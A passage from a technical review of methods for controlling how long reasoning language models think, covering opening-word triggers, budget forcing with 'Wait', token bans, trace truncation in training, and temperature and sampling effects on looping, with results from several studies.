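| −4 (towards long) | 95.8%, 4,199 tokens | 73.8%, 14,255 tokens |

This gives several intermediate lengths, and also a setting beyond the model's normal one. But the same setting affects different models by different amounts. A push of +16 shortened replies on MATH-500 by 76% for this model and by only 20% for QwQ-32B. The method also requires access to the model's activations, so only someone who runs the model can use it.

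Yang and colleagues also used Mid-Think as a format for further reinforcement learning. Training Qwen3-8B on Mid-Think replies took 46 hours, compared with 54 for full traces. When tested on AIME with ordinary thinking, the model scored 72.4% after Mid-Think training and 69.8% after standard training. It had scored 71.6% before either, so most of the difference comes from standard training lowering the score.

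### Why "We" works on one model and fails on another

In 2025, Lin and colleagues wrote that they did not know why opening words have this effect. If "Okay" worked because of its meaning or the networks' architecture, it should work on any similar model. Yang and colleagues tested this with DASD-4B-Thinking, whose traces usually begin with "We need". In that model, "We" received the most attention of any word. They used "We" in the Mid-Think format on both that model and Qwen3-8B, which normally begins with "Okay".

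| Model, on MATH-500 | Start of the reply | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASD-4B-Thinking | no trace | 82.4% | 2,219 |
| DASD-4B-Thinking | Mid-Think with "We" | 88.8% | 2,796 |
| DASD-4B-Thinking | full trace | 90.8% | 3,516 |
| Qwen3-8B | no trace | 83.2% | 1,013 |
| Qwen3-8B | Mid-Think with "We" | 82.2% | 1,104 |
| Qwen3-8B | Mid-Think with "Okay" | 92.3% | 2,753 |
| Qwen3-8B | full trace | 94.6% | 5,557 |

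Qwen3-8B behaved the same with "We" as it did with only the empty block. On DASD-4B-Thinking, the same word recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy. Whether a word works as a trigger therefore depends on the model's habits, which suggests that the effect comes from the training examples.

Those examples are often related, because developers commonly train new models on traces from older reasoning models, and the new models pick up the same phrasing. Yang and colleagues found "Okay" as an opening in the output of DeepSeek's and Qwen's models and in OpenR1-Math-220k, a public training set. A model trained on thousands of long traces that start with "Okay" may well learn to follow "Okay" with a long trace.

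Nguyen and colleagues attribute the large effect of such a small cue to the training data. In their account, the R1-Distill models learned from both direct solutions by DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 traces with backtracking and checking. The examples don't show why a problem received one style rather than the other, so the model never learns what the choice should depend on. At the start of a trace, it therefore picks a style from superficial signals, and the first word commits it to that style.

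They tested this idea on a toy problem in which each letter stands for a number and depends on another letter. Two chains of sums lead away from the start, and only one reaches the letter in the question. Small models trained on solutions that took the right chain without explaining the choice grew increasingly confident in their first step, even when it was wrong. Just reordering the equations could make them switch chains. When each training solution began with a sentence explaining which chain leads to the target, a model with half a billion parameters solved 93% of new problems in one attempt and almost always solved them at least once in 32 attempts.

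The toy problem shows that a model can learn to choose badly when its examples leave out the reason for a choice. Nguyen and colleagues studied the R1-Distill models as DeepSeek released them, so extending this result to those models is an argument by analogy. The mismatch test has a similar gap, because DASD-4B-Thinking and Qwen3-8B differ in more than their usual opening, and Yang and colleagues do not report what "Okay" does to DASD-4B-Thinking. Settling the matter would require training two copies of one model on the same traces, with only the first word changed. Still, no rival explanation accounts as easily for why the trigger differs between models.

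### Does the first word still matter after 200 tokens?

The simplest explanation of how a first word affects length is that it shapes the next few sentences, which then shape the rest. For example, "Okay" leads to "so I have this problem here", and a trace that starts tentatively continues tentatively. If this were the only effect, the word itself would no longer matter once those sentences were written.

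*Beyond the Opening* (Liu, Yan et al., October 2026) tested this on R1-Distill models with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters. It first confirmed the basic pattern on GSM8K, where "Okay", "Alright", "To" and "First" opened over 92% of the traces, and forcing the models to start with "Okay" or "Alright" produced longer traces than forcing "To" or "First".

Then they took traces that had started with "Okay" or "Alright", cut them off after 200 tokens, replaced only the first token, and let the model continue. The table shows how many more reasoning tokens the model wrote on GSM8K and how often its final answer was correct.

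| Model | First token unchanged | Replaced by "To" | Replaced by "First" |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1,461 tokens, 88.6% | 419 tokens, 86.3% | 525 tokens, 86.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,019 tokens, 94.8% | 483 tokens, 93.7% | 347 tokens, 94.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1,348 tokens, 89.0% | 683 tokens, 86.6% | 666 tokens, 85.9% |

Changing one token 199 tokens back cut the remaining reasoning by 49% to 71% and lowered accuracy by at most about 3 points. So the word itself has an effect, apart from that of the sentences it prompts.

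In one example, a pet shop earns 50 cents on each goldfish and is 45% short of the 100 dollars it needs for a tank. The original trace ran for another 659 tokens. It contained a division showing that the shop had sold 110 goldfish, followed by several questions about whether that was right. With "First" in place of "Okay", the model generated another 224 tokens, did the same division and stopped after reaching the answer of 110 goldfish.

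Replacing "Okay" with "To" makes the trace's original opening, "Okay, so I need to figure out", ungrammatical. Confusion from this edit probably didn't cause the model to stop early, because a confused model would presumably get many more answers wrong than the accuracy figures show.

The reverse edit made traces longer. On MATH-500, Liu and colleagues took traces of at least 200 tokens that the 1.5B model had started with "To" or "First". When they kept the first token, the model wrote another 266 tokens on average and got 62.8% of the answers right. When they replaced it with "Okay", the model wrote another 2,260 and got 70.9% right.

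The opening words had less effect on programming. On HumanEval, replacing "Okay" or "Alright" with a short opening cut the remaining length by only 5% to 13%. On FOLIO, a set of logic questions, it cut the remaining length by 15% to 42%.

### Where in the trace the first word acts

Liu and colleagues next looked for the moments at which the first word makes a difference. They gave the model the same trace with two different first words and compared its predictions at every position. Let $p_i$ be the probability of token $i$ coming next if the trace began with "First", and $q_i$ the probability if it began with "Okay". Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares both sets of probabilities with their average, $m_i = (p_i + q_i)/2$:

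$$J = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

$J$ is zero when the first word does not change the prediction for the next token. With natural logarithms, it reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when the two predictions have no token in common.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a model has just stated its result and only the closing tag or "Wait" can follow. The model gives the closing tag a probability of 60% if the trace began with "First" and 20% if it began with "Okay", and "Wait" gets the remaining 40% or 80%. The averages are 40% for the closing tag and 60% for "Wait", and $J$ is about 0.09. In the middle of a multiplication, where only one digit can sensibly follow, $J$ would be close to zero.

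On both mathematics tests, a tenth of the positions accounted for between 69% and 82% of the total divergence, so at most points in a trace the first word hardly affects what comes next. The sensitive positions are more common near the beginning but also occur much later. Attention to the first word also tended to be higher at these positions than elsewhere.

Two interventions tested whether the first word affects length through these positions. In one, Liu and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the first token wherever $J$ exceeded a threshold, so that the model could not use the word directly when making those predictions. This closed 51% to 96% of the length gap between traces starting with "First" and those starting with "Okay". Blocking attention at every third position, regardless of $J$, affected more positions but closed less of the gap.

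This result goes further than the attention ratios in *Mid-Think* because it shows what happens when the attention is blocked. Blocking it sometimes narrowed the gap mainly by lengthening the traces that started with "First", rather than by shortening those that started with "Okay". On the FOLIO questions, the 7B model averaged 283 tokens after "First" and 926 after "Okay". With attention blocked at the lowest threshold, it averaged 682 and 909. Attention to "First" may therefore have been keeping those traces short.

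The other intervention swapped the predictions without changing attention. The trace kept its own first word, but at the sensitive positions the software drew the next token from the probabilities that the other first word would have produced. Traces starting with "First" became 3.7 to 7.9 times as long, and traces starting with "Okay" became 53% to 90% shorter. This is weaker evidence than the blocking experiment because the swap affects exactly the positions where the two predictions differ most, so a large change in length is not surprising. But it does show that changing a few choices is enough, since the swap affected fewer than 10% of positions in traces starting with "First".

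The targeted interventions were less successful on HumanEval. For two of the three models, blocking attention at every third position closed more of the gap than blocking it at the sensitive positions. Liu and colleagues point out that the first word has less effect on programming, and that their thresholds selected very few positions there. They tested the sensitive positions only as a group, so it is unclear whether a few of them account for most of the effect.

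These experiments suggest that the model returns to the first word whenever it has to decide whether to check, try something else or stop. This changes the account given by Nguyen and colleagues. If the first word only set the model on one of two paths, the next 199 tokens would already show which path it had taken, and replacing the word after them would come too late to matter.

### Who can use opening words?

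Most of this evidence comes from small, related models. Liu and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters, and all three of their models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Lin and colleagues and Yang and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, whose traces also tend to begin with "Okay". None of these studies tested a 2026 frontier model or a model trained on effort settings. The first words of a trace may have less effect on such models. The ellipsis lost most of its effect on a 1.5B model after more reinforcement learning, although Mid-Think still worked on Qwen3-32B.

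A trigger also has to match the model. Someone with a new open model could start as Lin and colleagues did, by collecting a few hundred traces, sorting them by length and comparing how they begin. If short and long traces start the same way, there may be no useful trigger.

The main practical obstacle to all these methods is that they require writing the first tokens of the model's trace. Anyone running an open model can do this easily, but many commercial services hide the trace and do not let customers write any part of it. Those customers could only ask the model to start its reasoning with a certain word, and the models that Kwon and colleagues tested rarely followed instructions about their traces.

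## What happens when a trace is cut short or forced to continue?

Software can also step in at the end of a trace and hold it to an exact limit, which a request or an opening word cannot do. Cutting a trace short lowers accuracy on hard problems, but the loss is much smaller if the software closes the trace and lets the model answer than if the reply runs out of tokens. Forcing a model to continue can add a few points of accuracy when it has stopped too early, but too many forced continuations lower accuracy.

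### How budget forcing works

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, proposed budget forcing, which can either shorten or lengthen a trace. The software counts tokens while the model writes, and intervenes in two situations:

1. The trace reaches a maximum length. The software inserts the closing tag, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", and the model answers from what it has written so far.
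2. The model picks the closing tag too early. The software discards the tag, adds "Wait" to the trace and lets the model continue.

In one example, the model counted 2 r's in "raspberry". When "Wait" replaced the closing tag, the model reread the question, spelled out the word again and answered 3.

These experiments used s1-32B, a chat-tuned Qwen2.5 model that the researchers had fine-tuned on 1,000 hard questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. Budget forcing raised its accuracy from 50.0% to 56.7% on the 2024 AIME, from 56.6% to 59.6% on GPQA Diamond and from 92.6% to 93.0% on MATH-500. Those gains are two more correct answers out of 30, six out of 198 and two out of 500, with one greedy run per test, so chance could explain much of them.

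Muennighoff and colleagues also compared several words. In each row below except the first, the software blocked the closing tag twice.

| Text added to the trace | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| no intervention | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| nothing, tag blocked | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

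When the software blocked the end-of-thinking tag without adding a word (second row), the model got 14 more MATH-500 problems wrong, so extra tokens alone didn't help. The model solved only one more AIME problem with "Wait" than with "Hmm". Gains on AIME levelled off by the sixth time the software blocked the tag, and blocking it too often could send the model into a loop.

### Does "Wait" keep helping?

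*Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) took the method much further, using three R1-Distill models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. One procedure kept replacing the closing tag with "Wait", up to the models' 32,000-token output limit. The other added "Wait" until the trace reached an exact length, between 256 and 16,384 tokens, and then let it close.

With the first procedure, accuracy rose and then fell for every model on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME. The 1.5B model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 82.2% at an average of 385 tokens to 87.3% at 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. With exact lengths, accuracy also declined as the budget grew.

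The fall is better evidence than the rise. The left end of each curve comes from capping traces below their normal length, so part of the rise may reflect only the harm of cutting them short. But nearly 16,000 tokens is an extreme amount of reasoning for school mathematics, so results at that length are weak evidence about the effect of one or two extra checks.

Forcing a model to continue reasoning even once tended to make its translations worse. Li, Ji and Tiedemann (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation*, inserted "wait" once when a model was about to stop, which often lengthened the trace by 100 to 200 tokens. They tested eight models at two budgets and scored the translations in four ways, and 55 of the 64 scores fell. Those scores aren't 64 independent tests, since all four measures rate the same translations, but the direction is clear. Most of these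 models also gained little from longer reasoning in general, as their translation quality barely changed between a budget of 100 tokens and one of 2,000.

### Why can the same word help or hurt?

A forced continuation can fix a wrong answer or spoil a right one. If a model has accuracy $a$, fixes a share $c$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $b$ of its right ones, its new accuracy is

$$a' = a + (1-a)\,c - a\,b$$

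Suppose a model is 80% accurate and fixes 20% of its errors. If it also changes 2% of its right answers to wrong ones, accuracy rises to 82.4%. If it changes 6%, accuracy falls to 79.2%. A more accurate model has fewer errors to fix and more right answers it could lose.

If the rates were fixed, repeated continuations would move accuracy steadily towards $c/(b+c)$, or 91% in the first case, and accuracy would never rise and then fall. The rise and fall that Ghosal and colleagues found therefore suggests that the rates change along the way. Perhaps the first continuations fix the easy errors, and later ones mostly give the model chances to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

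Ghosal and colleagues offer a different explanation. They argue that "Wait" mainly makes the answers more random, and that the early gains are an illusion. In their simplified model, the answers follow a bell curve with variance $\sigma_\pi^2$, and the reward follows another bell curve with variance $\sigma_r^2$. If the two centres are a distance $d$ apart, the expected reward is

$$E[r] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi S}}\, e^{-d^2/(2S)}, \qquad S = \sigma_\pi^2 + \sigma_r^2$$

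This is highest when $S = d^2$. If the model's typical answer is far from the right one, spreading the answers out helps at first because some of them land near the right one, but too much spread leaves fewer there. If the typical answer is already right, $d$ is zero and any extra spread hurts.

As a test, they sampled several answers from the 1.5B model after each "Wait". The answers did become more varied, with a steep increase around the point where accuracy began to fall. But drift would have the same effect, since a model that moves from one right answer to several wrong ones also gives more varied answers.

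The randomness account explains a later experiment less well. Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, tried to improve on "Wait". They added one new token to each model's vocabulary, gave it the same internal representation as "Wait", and then used reinforcement learning to adjust only the new token's representation. The table shows accuracy on AIME and a corrected version of GSM8K when the software could replace the closing tag up to three times.

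| Model and test | No forcing | "Wait" | Trained token |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.1% | 80.1% | 83.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 88.8% | 91.7% | 94.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 78.4% | 84.9% | 93.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 23.9% | 23.9% | 24.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 46.1% | 47.2% | 46.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AIME 2024 | 35.7% | 38.4% | 41.3% |

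Real correction is a better explanation than added randomness, at least for GSM8K, because a model that already gets 78% of problems right is unlikely to reach 94% by becoming more random. The R1-Distill models often start easy problems in a short, direct style that skips checking, and forcing them to continue may prompt them to check. That would also explain why the gains are largest on the easy test, though nobody has tested this directly.

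The trained token clearly helped only where "Wait" also helped. An explicit instruction, "Critique your previous step and try again", did not improve the Llama model's score on GSM8K (77.8%). The literal meaning of the added text seems to matter less than what the model has learned to write after it, as with the opening words of a trace.

Ringel and colleagues also found that the scoring method can reverse the result. When they accepted only answers in a box, "Wait" appeared to lower the 1.5B model's accuracy on GSM8K from 66.0% to 62.9%, because it made the model less likely to box its answers. When a second model judged the unboxed answers, "Wait" raised accuracy from 78.1% to 80.1%. The trained token's gain shrank from 14.8 points to 5.6 under this fairer scoring.

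Models can also correct themselves in a separate step. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen3 models to improve their own translations, 500 to 1,000 tokens of reasoning raised quality for models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Without a reasoning budget, the revision was often no better than the first translation, or worse. A complete draft may give a model something more definite to check than the word "wait" does in the middle of a trace.

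Extra tokens may be better used for several independent attempts. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, Ghosal and colleagues got up to 22% higher accuracy by splitting the tokens among separate traces and taking the most common answer than by extending a single trace.

### What if the model cannot write "Wait"?

If much of the checking after "Wait" is unnecessary, banning the word should save tokens with little loss of accuracy. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a list of 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "maybe" and "check". Their tokens were given a large negative score at every step, which reduced their probability to almost zero. The table shows the changes in reply length and accuracy, averaged over five runs.

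| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | −30%, +4.3 points | −16%, −2.0 points | −31%, +1.3 points |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | −29%, +6.0 points | −26%, −0.7 points | −23%, +3.3 points |
| Qwen3-32B | −13%, −0.8 points | −16%, +2.0 points | −14%, −2.2 points |

A two-point change on AIME is three answers out of 150, so most of these accuracy changes are too small to interpret. The reductions in length are consistent, though smaller than the 27% to 51% in the paper's abstract, which also covers questions about images and video. The ban lowered accuracy more on some of those questions. On the EMMA-mini test, Kimi-VL, a model that reasons about images, gave replies that were 60% shorter and lost 7.3 points of accuracy.

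The models still checked their work under the ban. In one example, Qwen3-32B factored an equation and rejected an invalid solution without using any of the banned words. "Wait" can prompt a correction, as in the raspberry example, but models can also make corrections without it.

### Running out of tokens or answering early

Limiting the length of the whole reply is the crudest way to shorten a trace, because the reply may end before the model has answered. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that lowering the limit from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048 reduced Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 62.4% to 31.9%. At the lower limit, 93% of replies were cut off.

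Budget forcing gives the model a chance to answer before it reaches the token limit. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on Qwen3.5-4B with the same total number of tokens. If the trace was still unfinished near the limit, the software inserted the closing tag and a cue for the answer.

| Test | Total limit | Reply just stops | Software forces an answer |
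|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 4,216 | 0.6% | 9.4% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 16,504 | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 4,112 | 4.0% | 60.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 16,400 | 69.5% | 75.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 32,784 | 78.1% | 77.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 5,120 | 5.3% | 19.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 66,560 | 44.4% | 54.3% |

The large gain on GPQA at the lowest limit is partly due to lucky guessing. GPQA questions have four options, so a random guess is right a quarter of the time. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing almost never works, and the gain there was only 9 points. Still, 60% is far above chance, so the model had often done enough reasoning to answer long before it would have stopped.

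Forcing an answer also helps when a trace is stuck in a loop. In the programming experiments by Twist and colleagues, 94% of the traces that used all 32,000 tokens contained a loop, defined as at least three full repeats covering 2,000 characters or more. More tokens are unlikely to help such a trace. For the models most prone to looping, closing the trace at a set budget could raise accuracy and reduce the number of tokens used per correct answer. It also gave more direct control than prompts did.

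*Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) reports a similar benefit in NVIDIA's model for text, images, audio and video. NVIDIA added a reasoning budget of 13,000 tokens to a limit of 16,384, which reserved some tokens for the answer. The budget raised accuracy from 80.3% to 82.8% on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, and from 67.5% to 70.3% on questions about videos. NVIDIA suggests that the budget ended loops and needlessly long traces.

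### How to close a trace without spoiling the answer

An abrupt cut can land in the middle of a calculation, before the model has any result to report. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a gentler procedure. When the trace reaches its token budget, the software waits for the next line break, so that the model can finish its sentence, and inserts the closing tag there. If no line break comes within another 500 tokens, it inserts the tag anyway.

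Even so, NVIDIA found that a version of the model without training for early closure wrote longer answers to make up for the missing reasoning, so the cap saved less than it seemed to. With short budgets, the model also often wrote a second closing tag, as if it were still inside the trace.

A closing sentence can make the transition from reasoning to answer less abrupt. When a Qwen3 trace reaches its budget, the software adds a sentence in the model's voice before the closing tag, to the effect that the user's time is limited and the model must answer now. s1's "Final Answer:" cue has a similar purpose but comes after the tag.

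NVIDIA's main solution is to train on traces that end early. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cut 3% of the training traces at random lengths and kept the original answers, so the model saw many good answers that followed unfinished traces. In Nemotron Nano 2, such training eliminated the longer answers and the repeated tags. *Nemotron 3 Super* added a separate stage of 350 training steps and, in that stage, cut 12% of traces that the model itself had written.

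In the recipe for Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA excluded the closing tags in cut traces from the training signal, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, which reuses the recipe. Training normally teaches a model to predict every token in an example, so including those tags would teach it to stop reasoning at random points. With the tags excluded, the model learns to answer after an early closing tag without learning to write one early. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that users can combine the resulting budget control with either the regular or the medium-effort mode.

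Other methods encourage the model to finish before it reaches the limit. In the translation experiments, Li and colleagues raised the scores of the line break and the closing tag once a trace had used about 95% of its budget, and inserted both only if the model still hadn't stopped. *BudgetThinker* (2025) inserts special tokens into the trace to mark how much of the budget remains, from seven eighths down to one eighth, and trains the model to use them. The software counts the tokens, so the model doesn't have to track its own length. BudgetThinker still cuts the trace at the limit, but the markers allow the model to start wrapping up before then.

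A fixed budget is the same whether or not the model already has its answer. Software could instead ask for a provisional answer every few hundred tokens and end the trace once, say, three in a row agree. The potential savings are large on easier problems. In the *Mid-Think* experiments, Qwen3-14B lost only about two points on MATH-500 when it answered from the first 40% of its traces. But several answers in a row can agree and still be wrong. On GPQA, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy with forced answers rose from 60% at about 4,000 tokens to 79% at about 65,000, so at least about 19% of its answers changed from wrong to right in between. A rule that stopped too soon would have missed some of these corrections.

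### When a training limit becomes a habit

Developers also cap traces during reinforcement learning because long replies take a lot of compute, and the cap can still affect the model after training. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics problems with a cap of about 8,000 tokens and gave no reward to replies that hit it. They tested the trained model on AIME with various token limits. For comparison, they fine-tuned the original model on two sets of its own correct solutions. One set had traces that ended naturally within about 4,000 tokens, and the other had longer traces that they had cut at that length.

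| Limit during the test | Original model | Reinforcement learning with 8,000 cap | Fine-tuned on naturally short traces | Fine-tuned on cut traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% | 0.3% | 7.1% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% | 7.8% | 18.5% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% | 30.3% | 26.1% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% | 63.5% | 37.7% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% | 83.0% | 40.4% |

After reinforcement learning, the model performed far better with a limit of 8,000 tokens, but raising the limit above 16,000 gave no further gain. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this budget internalization. They found the same pattern in a Gemma and a Nemotron model, though all three models are small, with four to five billion active parameters. A developer who tested the model only at 8,000 tokens would see a large improvement but wouldn't see that it no longer benefits from longer limits.

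Fine-tuning on traces that were cut short did similar damage, but fine-tuning on naturally short traces did none. The harm therefore comes from teaching the model to stop before it has finished, whether through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

Zavidnyi and colleagues tested whether "Wait" could undo the habit in a version trained with a cap of about 4,000 tokens. They removed the model's answer and closing tag, added "Wait" and let it continue, up to four times, with a limit of 64,000 tokens. On AIME, the model wrote about 2,600 more tokens, but its accuracy didn't change. With a similar number of extra tokens, accuracy rose by 2.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench.

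They conclude that the training compressed the model's reasoning rather than merely teaching it to stop early. The experiment only partly supports this. The original model averaged about 27,000 tokens on AIME and the trained one about 5,000. Even the extended traces were less than a third as long as the original's. Using "Wait" four times did not bring back long reasoning, but we don't know what the trained model could do with another 20,000 tokens.

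These results may not apply to NVIDIA's training on cut traces. Every example in the damaging fine-tuning run had a cut trace, while NVIDIA cut only a small share of its examples and, at least in the Ultra recipe, kept the model from learning to write the early closing tags. No experiment has compared the two recipes directly, so it is unclear how many cut traces a model can learn from before it begins stopping early on its own.

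Zavidnyi and colleagues also tried closing the unfinished traces during reinforcement learning and letting the model answer, instead of giving those replies no reward. The trained model kept nearly all of its accuracy at 64,000 tokens (77.2%) but lost the gain at 8,000 tokens, where it scored 7.0%.

The habit lowered scores much less on other tasks. On LiveCodeBench, the version trained with an 8,000-token cap shortened its average reply from about 38,000 tokens to 8,000 and lost only 1.0 point at the 64,000-token limit. On GPQA, its replies were less than half as long as the original model's, and it lost 2.2 points.

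## How do temperature and other sampling choices change reasoning length?

The sampling rule picks every token in a trace, so it affects length, though not always in the same direction. Raising the temperature above zero shortens traces when a model would otherwise get stuck repeating itself. When such loops are rare, a higher temperature can lengthen traces or have little effect. Other methods shorten traces more directly, by raising the probability of the end token alone or by drawing several traces and keeping the ones that finish first.

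### Why does one prompt give traces of different lengths?

At any temperature above zero, some of the tokens depend on chance, sometimes including the opening word or a late "Wait", and each of these tokens changes what is likely to follow.

Reasoning lengths would vary a lot even without such turning points. If the closing marker again has a constant 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing at each step, a trace has a $0.999^n$ chance of running past $n$ tokens. One trace in ten would end within about 105 tokens, and one in ten would run past 2,300.

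One trace is therefore a poor measure of how much a model reasons about a question. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) compared trace lengths with the time people took to answer the same 160 questions. With one greedy trace per question, gpt-oss-20b's token counts correlated at 0.41 with human response times, after adjusting for question length. With the average of 25 traces at a temperature of 1, the correlation was 0.55, and the figure settled after 19 runs. Arthur changed the temperature and the number of traces together, so either could explain the increase. But averaging should help, because the random error in an average of $k$ traces shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$.

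Greedy decoding removes this variation, since the same prompt should always give the same trace. With reasoning models, however, that trace often never ends.

### How greedy decoding traps a model in a loop

Suppose a model has just finished a paragraph of checking and assigns a 60% probability to repeating it and 40% to trying something new. With sampling at a temperature of 1, it would write the paragraph two and a half times on average before moving on. With greedy decoding, it would always pick the 60% option and keep repeating the paragraph.

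Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, measured how often nine open reasoning models loop. They sampled 20 replies to each AIME problem from 2024 and 2025 at six temperatures from 0 to 1. A reply counted as looping if the same 30 consecutive words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperatures and looped less as the temperature rose.

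| Model | Looping replies at low temperature |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

The last two rows are the most informative because OpenThinker3-1.5B learned to reason from QwQ-32B's traces. If it had copied QwQ-32B perfectly, it would loop as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that loops come largely from errors in learning. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more often on harder problems, in 51% of its replies to the hardest third and 13% of its replies to the easiest third.

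### Two kinds of learning error

Pipis and colleagues describe two ways in which imperfect learning can produce a loop. In one, the model can't tell which next step is right, so it falls back on something easy, such as restating a fact. Suppose the training traces go back over old ground with probability $p$ and otherwise take the correct next step. A model that can't distinguish the correct step from $n - 1$ others does best in training by spreading its probability evenly over all $n$ of them. Greedy decoding then goes back whenever

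$$p > \frac{1-p}{n}$$

If the model goes back with probability $p = 0.3$ and splits the rest evenly among $n = 5$ steps forward, each step forward gets only 14%. Greedy decoding therefore goes back every time, although the traces the model learned from went forward 70% of the time. OpenThinker3-1.5B seemed to do this on a problem about pairing letters into two-letter words, where it kept repeating how the words are formed. When QwQ-32B took over just before the final loop, it made progress, even with greedy decoding.

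In the other kind of loop, the model moves forward but makes the same choice each time it returns to a decision. Several options may be equally good, but the model consistently favors one slightly. On a problem about numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B made the same mistake several times, each time reaching a contradiction and starting again.

These causes are hard to separate in a real model, so Pipis and colleagues built an artificial task. A start point leads to a hub with five branches, and the model has to reach the end of one particular branch. They trained small models, with about 85 million parameters, on written-out walks through these maps. To create the first kind of error, they used walks that usually took the right branch at the hub, which is very hard to learn, but often returned to the start, which is easy to learn. To create the second, they used walks that took random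 branches and restarted after each wrong one.

The table gives results from the corrected version of the paper, which fixed a mistake in how the small models were trained. Length is the average at temperature 1.

| Source of loops | Greedy accuracy | Accuracy at temperature 1 | Length | Length for a perfect learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right branch hard to identify | near 0% | 72% | 67.4 | 24.6 |
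| Persistent preference among equal branches | 44% | about 99% | 29.6 | 29.9 |

Raising the temperature greatly reduced looping in both cases, but it brought length back to normal only in the second. In the first, where the right branch was hard to identify, the model still gave that branch too little probability, so its reasoning ran 2.7 times as long as necessary. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap when the learning errors are large.

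Real models fit this pattern, since both OpenThinker3 models wrote longer replies than QwQ-32B even at temperatures where loops had mostly disappeared. This is only loose support, because a smaller model could need more tokens for other reasons, such as making more mistakes and having to fix them.

Loops also become harder to escape as they repeat. In real traces, the model's probabilities look normal when a loop begins, then increasingly favor repetition. A higher temperature is therefore more useful early in a loop than after many repeats. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this growing preference for repetition in the artificial task by making just one training walk in a thousand an endless loop.

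Changing the training data can remove some loops. When the training walks slightly favoured unvisited branches, the small model solved every map with greedy decoding and never repeated a branch. Nobody has shown that this works for a full-size reasoning model.

### What do top-p and top-nσ add?

A high temperature also gives more probability to tokens that make no sense, so most software limits the choice to a set of plausible tokens. Top-p sampling ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, often 0.9 or 0.95. Top-nσ works on the scores that the model produces before the software converts them into probabilities. It keeps token $i$ if

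$$z_i \ge z_{\max} - n\sigma$$

where $z_{\max}$ is the highest score and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the scores. Temperature divides every score by the same number, which shrinks the gaps and the standard deviation equally. The group of tokens that top-nσ keeps is therefore the same at every temperature.

Suppose again that, at a temperature of 1, the closing marker has a probability of 60%, "Wait" 30% and "So" 10%. Top-p with $p = 0.9$ then keeps the closing marker and "Wait". At a temperature of 2, those two add up to only about 81%, so top-p also keeps "So". If these three tokens were the whole vocabulary, top-nσ with $n = 1$ would keep only the closing marker and "Wait" at both temperatures.

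With a real vocabulary, raising the temperature can greatly increase the number of tokens a sampling rule keeps. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, counted the tokens that each rule kept while ten models wrote long texts. Between temperatures of 1 and 2, the median rose from 2 tokens to about 90,000 for top-p but stayed at 1 for top-nσ.

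Tests of these rules also included reasoning models with a limit of 32,000 tokens. Scores on problems from the AIME and HMMT mathematics competitions are averages over six models, and scores on problems from AIME and the hardest level of MATH-500 are averages over four.

| Sampling | AIME and HMMT | AIME and hardest MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 30.6% | 42.1% |
| Top-p, temperature 0.6 | 42.4% | 57.2% |
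| Top-p, temperature 1 | 37.5% | 57.1% |
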